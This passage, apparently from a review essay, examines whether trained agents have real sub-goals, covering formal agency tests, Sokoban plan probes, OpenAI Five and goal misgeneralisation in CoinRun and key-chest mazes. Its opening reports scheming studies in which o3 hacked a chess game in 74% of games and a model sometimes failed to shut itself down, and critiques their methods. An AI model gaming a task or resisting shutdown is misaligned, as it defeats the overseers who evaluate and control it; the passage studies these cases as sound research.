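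Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, see the same weaknesses in research on whether language models "scheme", meaning that they covertly pursue aims their developers don't want. They complain that this research relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, doesn't specify what would count as evidence and uses words that presuppose intent. In one study of whether models cheat at chess by hacking the game, the model o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept this as good evidence. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, even though a move that was simply bad would look the same.

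They also suggest changing a test's story while keeping its structure. Suppose a model is told both to finish some maths problems no matter what and to shut itself down, and it sometimes doesn't shut down. A model that is told to recommend one dessert, and also learns that another is better, might waver just as often. If so, the failure to shut down may just be a response to conflicting instructions rather than self-preservation.

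Summerfield and colleagues accept that agents built on language models often pursue helpful sub-goals without instructions, such as downloading a software library to solve a coding problem. They object to inferring hidden motives from weak evidence. The comparison with apes is a weaker criticism of research on games, where nobody prompts the agents and researchers can collect data from millions of rounds. Loaded description is still a problem, because words like "hider", "shelter" and "fort" describe the agents' movements in terms of aims before anyone has tested for them.

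### Agents as systems that would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a formal test for agency that doesn't depend on appearances. They define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock of the right size can block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the opposite way 25% of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

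0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, and lets it practise. Choosing left now gives the 0.70 chance. A mouse that switches to left is responding to what its choices lead to, while a mouse with a fixed habit will keep choosing right.

A thermostat fails this test because, if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on in cold rooms. Braitenberg's vehicle fails too, because it would drive away from lamps if somebody swapped the connections to its wheels. But Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, since designers who knew about the cooler would have built the thermostat differently.

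They reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because its weights are fixed and it won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. In the "quadrant" arena of hide-and-seek, where agents couldn't lock ramps, the hiders pulled the ramp into their room instead. Those hiders trained in that arena, so the training process found the new method, even though the behaviour looks like the same aim pursued by other means. To test whether a finished hider can adapt, researchers would have to disable the locks after training. AdA is a better candidate for agency on this definition, because it discovered the rules of new tasks while its weights stayed fixed.

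### Scoring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a numerical measure. They start with a candidate goal, written as a utility function U that gives each outcome a value. They then predict what a system pursuing U would do at each level of competence, and measure how much better the best of these predictions is than a random guess.

For a single choice, the model gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows, the best action becomes more and more likely. If there are n possible actions, the score is

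MEG = max over β of E[ log π_β(action) − log(1/n) ]

where π_β is the predicted probability of the action and E is the average over what the system actually does. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right, and moves towards it 80% of the time. U is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction also gives a probability of 0.8 to moving towards the cheese, which requires β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Its average log probability is

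0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

A random guess gets ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the score is 0.19. The same calculation for other mice gives:

| Chance of moving towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.49 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always approaches it, because the cheese's position predicts the behaviour of both equally well. Multiplying the score by −1 for mice that do worse than chance would give the two different scores.

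The score depends only on behaviour, so a planner and a list of rules that produces the same actions get the same score. If Braitenberg's vehicle could only turn left or right and always turned towards the lamp, it would get the maximum score for approaching it.

The goal with the highest score may also not be the one that shaped the policy. In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal region on a grid while avoiding a cliff. The researchers extended the region and scored the optimal policy each time. Measured against the actual reward, the optimal policy scored 37.8 with the smallest region and 18.9 with the largest. The policy for the largest region headed for the nearest part of it, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its behaviour better. When the method searched for the most predictive goal, the score was 35.4.

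A theorem from MacDermott and colleagues raises another problem for claims about sub-goals. If an agent's choices affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, they score at least as high for some goal about that state as for any goal about the outcome. A hider's choices in the preparation phase affect later rewards only through the situation at the end of that phase. If they score highly for winning, they will also score at least as highly for bringing about some situation at the end of the phase, so this second score is not separate evidence that the hider has a sub-goal.

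The result also depends on which outcomes researchers consider. Any fully predictable policy gets the maximum score for the trivial goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. A goal that fits only by coincidence during training can also score as well as the true one, which makes goal misgeneralisation hard to detect. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that calculating the score after deliberately changing the environment might help, which would bring their approach closer to that of Kenton and colleagues.

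### Doubts about measurement and newer tests

Rajcic and Søgaard think that better formulas won't solve the problem. A mouse that eats cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese right now or an end to its hunger. An experimenter can rule out some of these by changing the maze, but finer distinctions will always remain. That seems true, but it is also true of people, and not knowing exactly what someone wants is a poor reason to conclude that they want nothing.

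They also tried to detect goals from networks' weights. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained another classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. It did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about game-playing agents, because the networks did not choose actions over time and had no use for sub-goals. The more successful Sokoban probes also used a network's activity during play rather than its weights.

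Newer methods try to separate factors that a single score combines. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a 2025 method by Everitt and colleagues that first measures what an agent can do in controlled tests, then calculates the best behaviour possible with those abilities. If the agent does worse than that, the shortfall suggests that it isn't fully using its abilities for the task, rather than that it lacks them. Arghal and colleagues combine behavioural tests with probes and treat goal-directedness as the result of beliefs, planning and action selection working together.

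*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari based on philosophy and American case law. Its scale for purpose starts at level 0, purely reactive behaviour with no representation of a goal. A system at level 1 can restate its goal but is easy to redirect, and one at level 2 keeps its goal within a single context or over a short period. The levels are meant to guide risk management, where whether a system persists may matter more than how. But persistence alone doesn't show that the system represents its goal, so a high grade wouldn't settle the sceptic's question.

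### When rules amount to a goal

Defenders of real sub-goals can reply that enough well-organised rules are a goal. If nine boxes and two ramps could each be anywhere on a 20 × 20 grid, there would be about 4 × 10²⁸ arrangements, far too many for an agent to learn a separate response to each. A hider must therefore learn to treat many arrangements alike. If it does so because a ramp could reach the shelter in all of them, its rules depend on the same fact as the supposed goal, and there may be little difference between saying it has the rules and saying it has the goal.

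The vehicle can handle endless lamp positions by responding to a simple difference in brightness, so the number of situations an agent handles isn't enough to settle whether its goals are read into the behaviour. That depends on which features its rules respond to. The best behavioural evidence of a goal would be a finished agent that achieves the same intermediate result in a new way when its usual method stops working.

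Researchers can also look inside the agent. If changing an internal state in a Sokoban agent changes where it pushes a box, the claim that it has a goal no longer rests only on how an observer describes its movement. Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems may implement the same goal differently, and that part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. These are good reasons not to expect one probe to work on every agent, but they don't rule out a finding about a particular agent.

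### Controls for a claim about sub-goals

A claim that an agent has formed a sub-goal, such as keeping ramps from seekers, should pass these controls:

1. Researchers define the behaviour in advance and report how often it occurs in all rounds, including the failures.
2. They compare the agent with an untrained one, and with one trained where the step is useless, such as an arena with ramps but nothing to climb into.
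3. They write down the simplest rules that could produce the behaviour, then test a situation in which the rules and the sub-goal lead to different actions.
4. They change what the agent's actions do without retraining it, for example by disabling the locks. If it fails to adapt, they check separately whether it has the ability to use another method.
5. People who don't know the hypothesis label the recordings, using neutral descriptions such as "moves the wedge to the wall".
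6. For a claim that the sub-goal exists inside the agent and causes its actions, researchers alter the internal state that supposedly represents it and check whether behaviour changes as predicted.

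## Are the sub-goals inside the agent?

Watching an agent play can't settle whether it has plans or whether plans are only our way of describing its behaviour, so several groups have looked inside trained agents. In some agents, researchers could only read a prediction of what would happen next. In an agent trained on the box-pushing game Sokoban, they could change the planned route, and the agent then followed the new one.

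### OpenAI Five

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy a building in the other's base. On the way they fight, collect gold and knock down towers and barracks. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only what is near its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a system called OpenAI Five on this game for ten months, mostly against its own latest version. In April 2019 it beat the world champions.

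Five copies of one network control the five heroes. Most of the network is a layer that keeps 4,096 numbers in memory, its hidden state, and updates them about seven times a second. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) gives the discount factor as 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984. A reward one minute (450 steps) away therefore has a weight of 0.93. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weight would be about 0.01.

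Training traced errors back through the network's memory for only 16 steps, or about 2.1 seconds. Connections over longer periods had to come from the value function, as in the example of the key and the locked door. This seems to have worked, because when Berner and his co-authors trained a skilled agent further with a γ that gave weight to rewards 6 to 12 minutes away, it won more games.

OpenAI Five chose only small actions, such as moving a short distance or attacking one unit, and nobody gave it larger ones such as "take the middle tower". Raiman and colleagues wanted to know whether something similar had formed in its hidden state anyway. They trained small networks, called decoders, to predict from the hidden state where a hero would go and which buildings it would soon help destroy. The target value for a building was 1 just before it fell and gradually lower at earlier steps, with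 0.78 at 30 seconds before the fall and 0.47 at 90 seconds. The decoders' errors on buildings did not feed back into the agent, so this training can't have put the information in the hidden state.

In the first game against the champions, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower at the top, which the team reached 27 seconds later. They then predicted an attack on a tower in the enemy base, but stopped when an enemy hero came to defend it. Raiman and colleagues conclude that the agent plans its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

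This evidence for planning is weaker than it sounds. A decoder finds a correlation, and the researchers didn't change the hidden state to see whether the heroes would go somewhere else. They also didn't compare their decoders with ones that saw only the agent's observations, which include the position and health of every visible unit. Five heroes walking towards a damaged tower are a strong clue to what will happen next. The decoders predicted better from later versions of the agent than from earlier ones, but there are two possible explanations. Training may have added information about the future to the hidden state, or a better team's attacks may be easier to predict.

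The decoders also predicted which of the team's own buildings the enemy would destroy. An agent doesn't aim to lose its own buildings, so its hidden state can contain information about a future event without containing a plan to cause it.

The training reward causes another problem. The agent received 5 for a win, between 2.25 and 4.5 for each tower destroyed, and 6 for each barracks, though every reward except the one for winning shrank as the game went on. Two thirds of the reward for a building arrived gradually as it lost health. Berner and colleagues based these rewards loosely on a kind of shaping that is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged, but they note that the guarantee doesn't apply to theirs. The agent was therefore rewarded directly for destroying towers and didn't have to work out that they mattered. The value function is computed from the same hidden state as the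 policy and has to predict rewards, so that state would probably contain information about falling towers even if the policy didn't use it.

Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment without the intermediate rewards. The agent learned much more slowly, but it still came to beat a scripted opponent consistently. It played the opening badly but coordinated its fights well towards the end. We would learn much more about unrewarded sub-goals by training decoders on that agent.

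OpenAI Five is good evidence that a network trained on two-second windows can do more than react to the last two seconds, but it doesn't show whether the network has a plan or only a good forecast.

### Reading a plan in Sokoban

Sokoban is much simpler than Dota 2, which allows stricter tests. In the version that Bush and colleagues used, the agent moves around an 8 × 8 grid with walls and has to push four boxes onto four targets. It can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level impossible. The agent loses 0.1 reward for each step, which favours short solutions but doesn't specify a route.

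The agent's network has three layers with 32 channels each. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the board. The network keeps these grids from one move to the next, and runs through its layers three times before each move. This design gives the network time and memory to work something out, but includes no search procedure or model of the game.

Bush and colleagues looked for two facts about each square:

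- the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square
- the direction in which it will next push a box off the square

Either answer can also be "never". Both depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could only work out the correct answers once a game had finished.

Each probe's input was only the 32 numbers that one layer held for a single square. The probe had 160 adjustable weights (32 for each of five possible answers), too few to solve a puzzle. Including the numbers for neighbouring squares hardly improved its predictions, so the network seems to store the forecast for each square in that square's own numbers.

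Together, the predictions for all the squares usually trace a path from each box to a target, although a step is sometimes missing. Bush and colleagues watched these paths change early in a game. In one level, the network traced a direct route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the direct route was impossible. In another, it switched a box to a different target.

Such examples could be a lucky selection, but the researchers also ran a statistical test. In 1,000 games, they made the agent stand still for the first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra passes through its layers. The probes' predictions of the agent's later moves improved during those passes, although nothing on the board had changed. The extra information therefore had to come from the network's own computation rather than from clues in the scene, which could still explain the probe results for OpenAI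 Five.

Extra time to think also helps the agent solve more levels, and this benefit appeared during training around the same time as the two kinds of forecast. Bush and colleagues checked the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million, and found a strong correlation between how well the probes did and how many more levels the agent solved with the extra time.

### Rewriting the plan

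A probe's output depends on the direction of the vector formed by the 32 numbers for a square. Bush and colleagues added the probe's direction for "never" to that vector to make the network represent "never" at that square. They could insert "left" or "down" in the same way.

They tested this on 400 specially designed levels. In half of them, the agent could take a short or a long path to the area with the boxes. In the other half, it could push one of the boxes to its target by a short or a long route. Left alone, the agent chooses the short way. The researchers wrote "never" on squares along the short way and a direction at the start of the long way. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long way. As a comparison, they added random directions of similar size:

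| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe directions | Agent's path, random directions | Box's path, probe directions | Box's path, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random results for the agent's path are surprisingly high and vary widely. The 27.8% in layer 3 is an average over five random sets with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so at least one set must have worked much more often than that. Perhaps any large disturbance on the short path can make the agent leave it. The box test in layer 3 is the most convincing result, because random changes almost never worked and the results varied much less.

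In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the route the probes decoded changed along with the agent's behaviour. This makes it very unlikely that the probes were decoding only a by-product of the agent's decisions. These sub-goals reach the third level of the three-level scale.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels of the same type of network, trained on 10 × 10 levels, and found that 59, which they call path channels, hold parts of the route. Twenty of these concern boxes, ten concern the agent and 29 combine several directions. If a "right" channel for boxes is strongly active at a square, the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Of the other 37 channels, eight hold the next action, eight mostly mark the positions of objects, and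 the researchers couldn't interpret the remaining 21.

To test this division, they erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, while letting the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Part of the difference comes from the larger number of path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. Bush and colleagues showed that changing the plan can steer the agent, and the erasures show that the agent usually needs its stored plan to solve difficult levels.

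Because each channel has a clear meaning, Taufeeque and colleagues could also work out from the network's weights how it builds the plan. Suppose that a row has a box on square 1 and a target on square 5. The agent must push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4, so a complete plan has the "right" channel active at all four. Somewhat simplified, the network does the following:

1. Filters that respond to boxes and targets activate the channel at both ends of the route, on squares 1 and 4.
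2. Other filters extend the route by one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. One round adds squares 2 and 3, and the two halves meet. Working from the box alone would have taken three rounds.
3. Where a route has to bend, weaker filters pass activity from the channel for one direction to the channel for another. Because they are weaker, routes tend to go straight when they can.
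4. Negative signals from targets and walls stop the route from running past the target or into a wall.
5. If a wall blocks square 4, the channel becomes negative there. The same filters that extend routes carry the negative value back along this one, which removes the dead end and lets another route develop.
6. If two good routes leave the box in different directions, their channels suppress each other until the stronger one wins.

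When the researchers cut the connections between a "down" and a "right" channel, both routes stayed active, which confirmed the last step. They also found separate channels for later moves. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, these channels store the second push until the agent has made the first.

Sceptics suggested that rules linking situations to responses could produce the behaviour that people call planning. The filters in this network are very simple rules, but they mostly link one part of a route to the next, and the network turns the route into a move only at the end. With these rules, it can build a route for a level it has never seen and drop the route if part of it turns out to be impossible. Braitenberg's vehicle, by contrast, contains no record of where it will be in a few seconds.

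Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimiser, a term from 2019 for a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The label seems fair here, but the goal isn't an exact copy of the reward. Although each step reduces the reward by 0.1, the activity in the path channels doesn't weaken as a route gets longer. The agent prefers short routes because their two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. This fits Turner's argument that reward shapes an agent's goals without necessarily becoming one of them.

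The account is still incomplete. It comes mainly from one trained network, although Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main features in four others.

### Other networks and other games

Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in similar agents that run through their layers only once per move, in a Sokoban agent with a different type of network, and in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. The result therefore doesn't depend on one network design or one game, though both games take place on small grids.

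Chess is a harder case because the opponent also makes moves. AlphaZero looks ahead because its designers built in a search, but a network could also learn to look ahead by itself. In 2024, Erik Jenner and his co-authors reported evidence of this in a chess-playing network. Bush and colleagues count this work among the few earlier attempts to look for such an ability inside a network, but note that it didn't investigate planning more widely. Looking ahead only requires a possible later move to affect the present choice, while planning, as they define it, also requires the network to form a course of action and judge it by its likely consequences.

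Both results also come from games in which the player sees the whole board.

### What a capable agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve enough multi-step goals, its choices contain a model of its world. This model is the probability P that a given action in a given situation leads to a particular next situation.

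In the proof, the agent must choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose a step on ice succeeds with probability 0.7, but the researcher doesn't know this. The agent can aim for either at most k successes in ten attempts or more than k, and its first action reveals which it chose. If k is 6, aiming for more than 6 succeeds 65% of the time, so a good agent chooses that. If k is 7, aiming for at most 7 succeeds 62% of the time, so it switches. From where the agent switches, the researcher can infer that the step succeeds about seven times in ten.

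Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for failure. Let n be the largest number of steps in a goal that the agent can handle, and let δ be its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, it achieves each goal at least 90% as often as the best agent would. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, this gives:

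| Steps in the goal (n) | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

An agent that handles very long goals must contain an accurate model of its environment, even if the agent fails most of the time. An agent that is only good at producing immediate results doesn't need one. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent does this perfectly, its choices need not reveal anything about the environment's transition probabilities.

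The theorem assumes a finite world with fixed rules, in which the agent sees everything and can get from any situation to any other. Sokoban doesn't meet the last condition, because a box pushed into a corner can never come out. The theorem also assumes that the agent achieves every goal up to the given length at the stated rate, although the proof uses only a small selection of them. In an experiment with a random world of 20 situations and five actions, the researchers recovered a fairly accurate model even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The model's average error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

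The theorem applies only to agents that accept goals as instructions, so it doesn't show that every capable game-playing agent must have sub-goals inside it. A hider in hide-and-seek has been trained on one reward and has no input through which anyone could ask it to do something else. The XLand agents do receive goals, but they see only part of their world. The instructions in the theorem also include the intermediate steps, so an agent could meet the theorem's conditions without ever coming up with a step itself.

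A model of the world isn't an aim either. An agent could predict exactly where a ramp would end up if pushed, yet have no tendency to push it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### Information that the agent doesn't use

Language models show how large the gap between having information and using it can be. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters as agents in two tasks. In one, the model had to cross a 5 × 5 grid with hidden obstacles. It could see only the neighbouring squares and had to remember what it had already seen. In the other, it had to find and buy a suitable product on a simulated shopping site. The models often alternated between the same two actions. The smallest did this at some point in 81% of its grid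 attempts.

The models may have been unable to tell which action was better. To check this, the researchers trained probes to read the relative value of each action from the models' activations. An action's value is how well things would go after it. For the grid, they calculated the correct values from the shortest path on the part of the map the model had seen. For the shop, they estimated them by letting the model continue 40 times after each click.

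These are the shares of decisions in which the probe and the model disagreed about the best action, and one of them was right:

| Task | Probe right, model wrong | Model right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 34.2–58.3% | 0.1–1.8% |
| Shop | 39.8–43.9% | 8.3–12.7% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the models represent the value of their options but often don't act on it. Another possible explanation, at least for the grid, is that the probe itself learned to turn the partial map into rough distances, since the map is easy to read from the activations and the probe was trained on 1,200 maps. The probe did beat a simple rule that ignored obstacles, including where the agent had to make a detour. A better control would have been a probe trained directly on the map, like the one Bush and colleagues used in Sokoban.

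Attempts to steer the models also leave room for doubt. Pushing the activations in the probe's direction had little or no consistent effect on the models' choices. The researchers then tried a second direction, found by comparing activations when values really differed, such as when a square was blocked and when it was free. Pushing in this direction did change the models' choices, mainly in the later layers. When they used the probe to pick the better action and the second direction to push the model towards it, the smallest model's success on the grid rose from 14% to 30%, and the largest model's from 59% to 68%. The system also replaced moves into known obstacles with the best valid move, which may explain some of the improvement.

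Whichever explanation is right, the agent may not choose the correct action even when a probe can read it out. In Sokoban, by contrast, the directions that the probes had learned were enough to redirect the agent.

### From small puzzles to richer worlds

The Sokoban experiments show that ordinary trial-and-error learning can produce sub-goals that exist inside a network and cause its actions. This refutes the claim that such sub-goals are always an observer's interpretation of the behaviour. It also supports Silver and colleagues' idea that a reward can lead to abilities it doesn't specify, since the network learned to search from both ends without being rewarded specifically for doing so.

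It is much less clear how far this extends. In Sokoban, the agent sees the whole board, has no opponent, and every push has a predictable result, so a route planned at the start stays valid unless the agent departs from it. In hide-and-seek, a hider sees only part of the arena and the seekers may do something unexpected, so a detailed plan could soon become useless. Training might then favour quick reactions, or looser plans that would be harder to detect.

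The Sokoban network is also unusually easy to interpret. It has a place for each square of the board, so a route across the board can appear as a route across the network. The researchers could guess which facts to look for, because almost everything that matters in Sokoban is a box or the agent moving in one of four directions. A sub-goal such as "keep the ramps away from the seekers" doesn't belong to any one square, and a network could represent it in many ways. If a probe failed to find it, the researchers might have tested for the wrong fact.

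These sub-goals are also modest. Boxes and targets are in view from the start, and every level requires the agent to put the boxes on the targets. The agent has to find a route, but unlike the seekers with ramps, it doesn't have to discover that a new kind of object could be useful. Bush and colleagues say that nobody has yet established whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

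OpenAI Five plays a game much closer to a rich world than Sokoban is, with hidden information, opponents and thousands of decisions, but the evidence about its plans is much weaker. A bigger network doesn't rule out the stronger test, though. Researchers could look in a trained hider for a signal that predicts where a ramp will end up, and check that this can't be predicted from the arena alone. They could then change the signal during the preparation phase. If the hider left that ramp alone and still locked the others, the case for a sub-goal would be about as strong as it is in Sokoban.

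## Do the learned aims hold up outside training?

Putting boxes on targets is always worth doing in Sokoban, so those experiments couldn't show what happens when a sub-goal stops being useful. An agent that pursues an intermediate state only because it leads to reward should stop pursuing it once it no longer does, while an agent acting from habit would continue.

The views make different predictions about behaviour outside training. A squirrel that maximised its reward would stop storing nuts if food became plentiful all year. On Turner's account, training could have made the squirrel value stored nuts for their own sake, so it might keep storing them. Those who credit the environment would first ask whether the squirrel had ever lived through a year of plenty.

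### A coin that moved

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels, where the only reward was 10 for collecting the coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the monsters and ran to the end, but they generally ignored the coin on the way.

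This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new setting competently pursues an aim that matched the reward only during training. It differs from a failure of ability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random. To separate the two formally, Langosco and colleagues test whether an agent's path is better explained by the agent heading for a particular place or by it following a fixed table of responses to whatever is in front of it. If the first explanation predicts the path better and the reward is still low, the agent has misgeneralised. They checked this on artificial paths in a 20 × 20 grid. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for paths that led reliably to the goal's old position and 0.07 for paths that wandered until they met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds and, like MacDermott and colleagues' score, uses only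 behaviour.

The value function in CoinRun had also learned the wrong thing. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers let agents walk through the end wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agents went through it all 114 times they reached it. Although both were trained on a reward for coins, the policy had apparently learned to go right and the value function to favour the wall. Unlike the agent in the example of the key and the locked door, these agents didn't simply follow their value estimates.

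### Keys that open nothing

Running right happened to lead to the coin, but it was not a sensible sub-goal in itself. Langosco and colleagues' experiment with keys and chests is more relevant to the question, because the agent came to overvalue keys, which it needed to open the chests.

The agent explores a maze, collecting keys to open chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the delay reduced its discounted return. Sometimes it spent the rest of the round trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen, leaving chests unopened.

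Nothing in training could have taught it to stop. Suppose that a training maze has 5 keys and 10 chests, and compare two rules:

- Collect another key if you hold fewer keys than there are chests left.
- Collect every key.

An agent that has picked up c keys and opened o of the training maze's 10 chests holds c − o keys and has 10 − o chests left to open. Under the first rule, it collects another key whenever it holds fewer keys than there are chests left, which means whenever c is less than 10. The training maze has only 5 keys, so this condition always holds and both rules lead to the same actions. Every reward the agent received in training was therefore consistent with both rules. In a test maze with 10 keys and 5 chests, an agent following the first rule stops after the fifth key, while one following the second collects all 10.

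Even training on a few mazes with spare keys might not have helped much, because collecting useless keys only slightly reduces the discounted reward. The agents had a discount factor of 0.999. If an agent already holds a key and the last chest is 10 steps away, going straight there multiplies the chest's reward by 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.990. Spending 40 steps on useless keys first multiplies it by 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.951. This 4% difference is only a weak training signal against the habit.

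Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys because it succeeds at collecting them more often than at opening chests, which makes collecting keys an easier aim to learn. They also cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when they trained on a stand-in for it. So valuing keys for their own sake also has a benefit where keys are scarce, because the agent doesn't have to work out what each one is for.

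The experiment therefore gives some support to both sides. Rewarding the agent only for chests taught it to pursue an intermediate aim competently, as Silver and colleagues would expect, but the aim wasn't context-sensitive. Arghal and colleagues' language model had a milder form of the same problem when it picked up keys it didn't need.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern with shields. Their agent earned 1 for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned nothing, but each one could destroy a monster. The agent trained in rounds of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present. In test rounds of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters early on, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It adapted partly, collecting fewer shields than an agent that always preferred them would have. Agents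 trained in rounds of 100 steps, which included some time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained in rounds of 200.

Another of their agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always chose the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and did far worse than an agent acting at random. The agent received its past rewards as an observation, so it could have noticed the penalties. Shah and colleagues didn't build this agent to fail, but they designed many of their other examples to show the problem. Such examples prove that a correct reward can lead to a wrong aim, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

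### How much variety prevents it

The coin was in the same place in all 100,000 of CoinRun's levels, though the levels differed in many other ways. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of a level could cope with coins anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in a maze with cheese in the top right corner, where agents continued to favour the corner until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

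Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how much variety agents need in their training levels. They call a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the wrong aim there lowers the agent's reward. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. An agent that pursues the wrong aim perfectly can lose reward only on those levels, and at most 1 on each, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If α is 0.01 and training only gets within 0.01 of the best average, training isn't guaranteed to remove the wrong aim.

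They trained agents in three kinds of maze, with α between 0.001% and 10%. When they drew the levels at random, agents needed about this share of distinguishing levels to learn the right aim:

| Task | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cheese | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Find the cheese | Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
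| Open chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The right amount of variety evidently depends on the task, and 2% would not have been enough in two of these three.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing levels by regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. An agent that hoards keys has high regret where chests are scarce, so it gets more practice on those levels. In theory, an agent that minimises its worst regret can't misgeneralise badly on any level the system can produce. All the regret-based methods worked in the first task when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most flexible method worked in all three tasks at every share above zero, including one level in 100,000.

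That last result relied on a program that solved each maze to find the best possible score, and most real tasks have no such program. When the same method instead used the agent's highest score so far, it did worse in keys and chests than choosing levels at random. On levels with few chests, agents rarely got a high score by luck, so their regret looked small.

All these remedies also need a simulator that can produce the revealing situation and a reward that is correct there. The researchers knew what to vary because they had arranged the problem themselves. Someone training an agent for the real world has to guess which of the many things that stay constant in training might change later. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised correctly when it instead kept learning in the test levels without reward information.

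### Aims that survive retraining

Retraining an agent that has learned a wrong aim may not remove that aim. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object such as a red cross in a maze, then retrained most of them on a different object. Afterwards they gave 108 agents a choice between two objects, using 276 pairs, many of which included colours or shapes the agents had never seen.

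The agents might have chosen erratically, or simply gone for whatever looked most like the latest target. Instead, they had fairly orderly preferences. Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that an agent chooses A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

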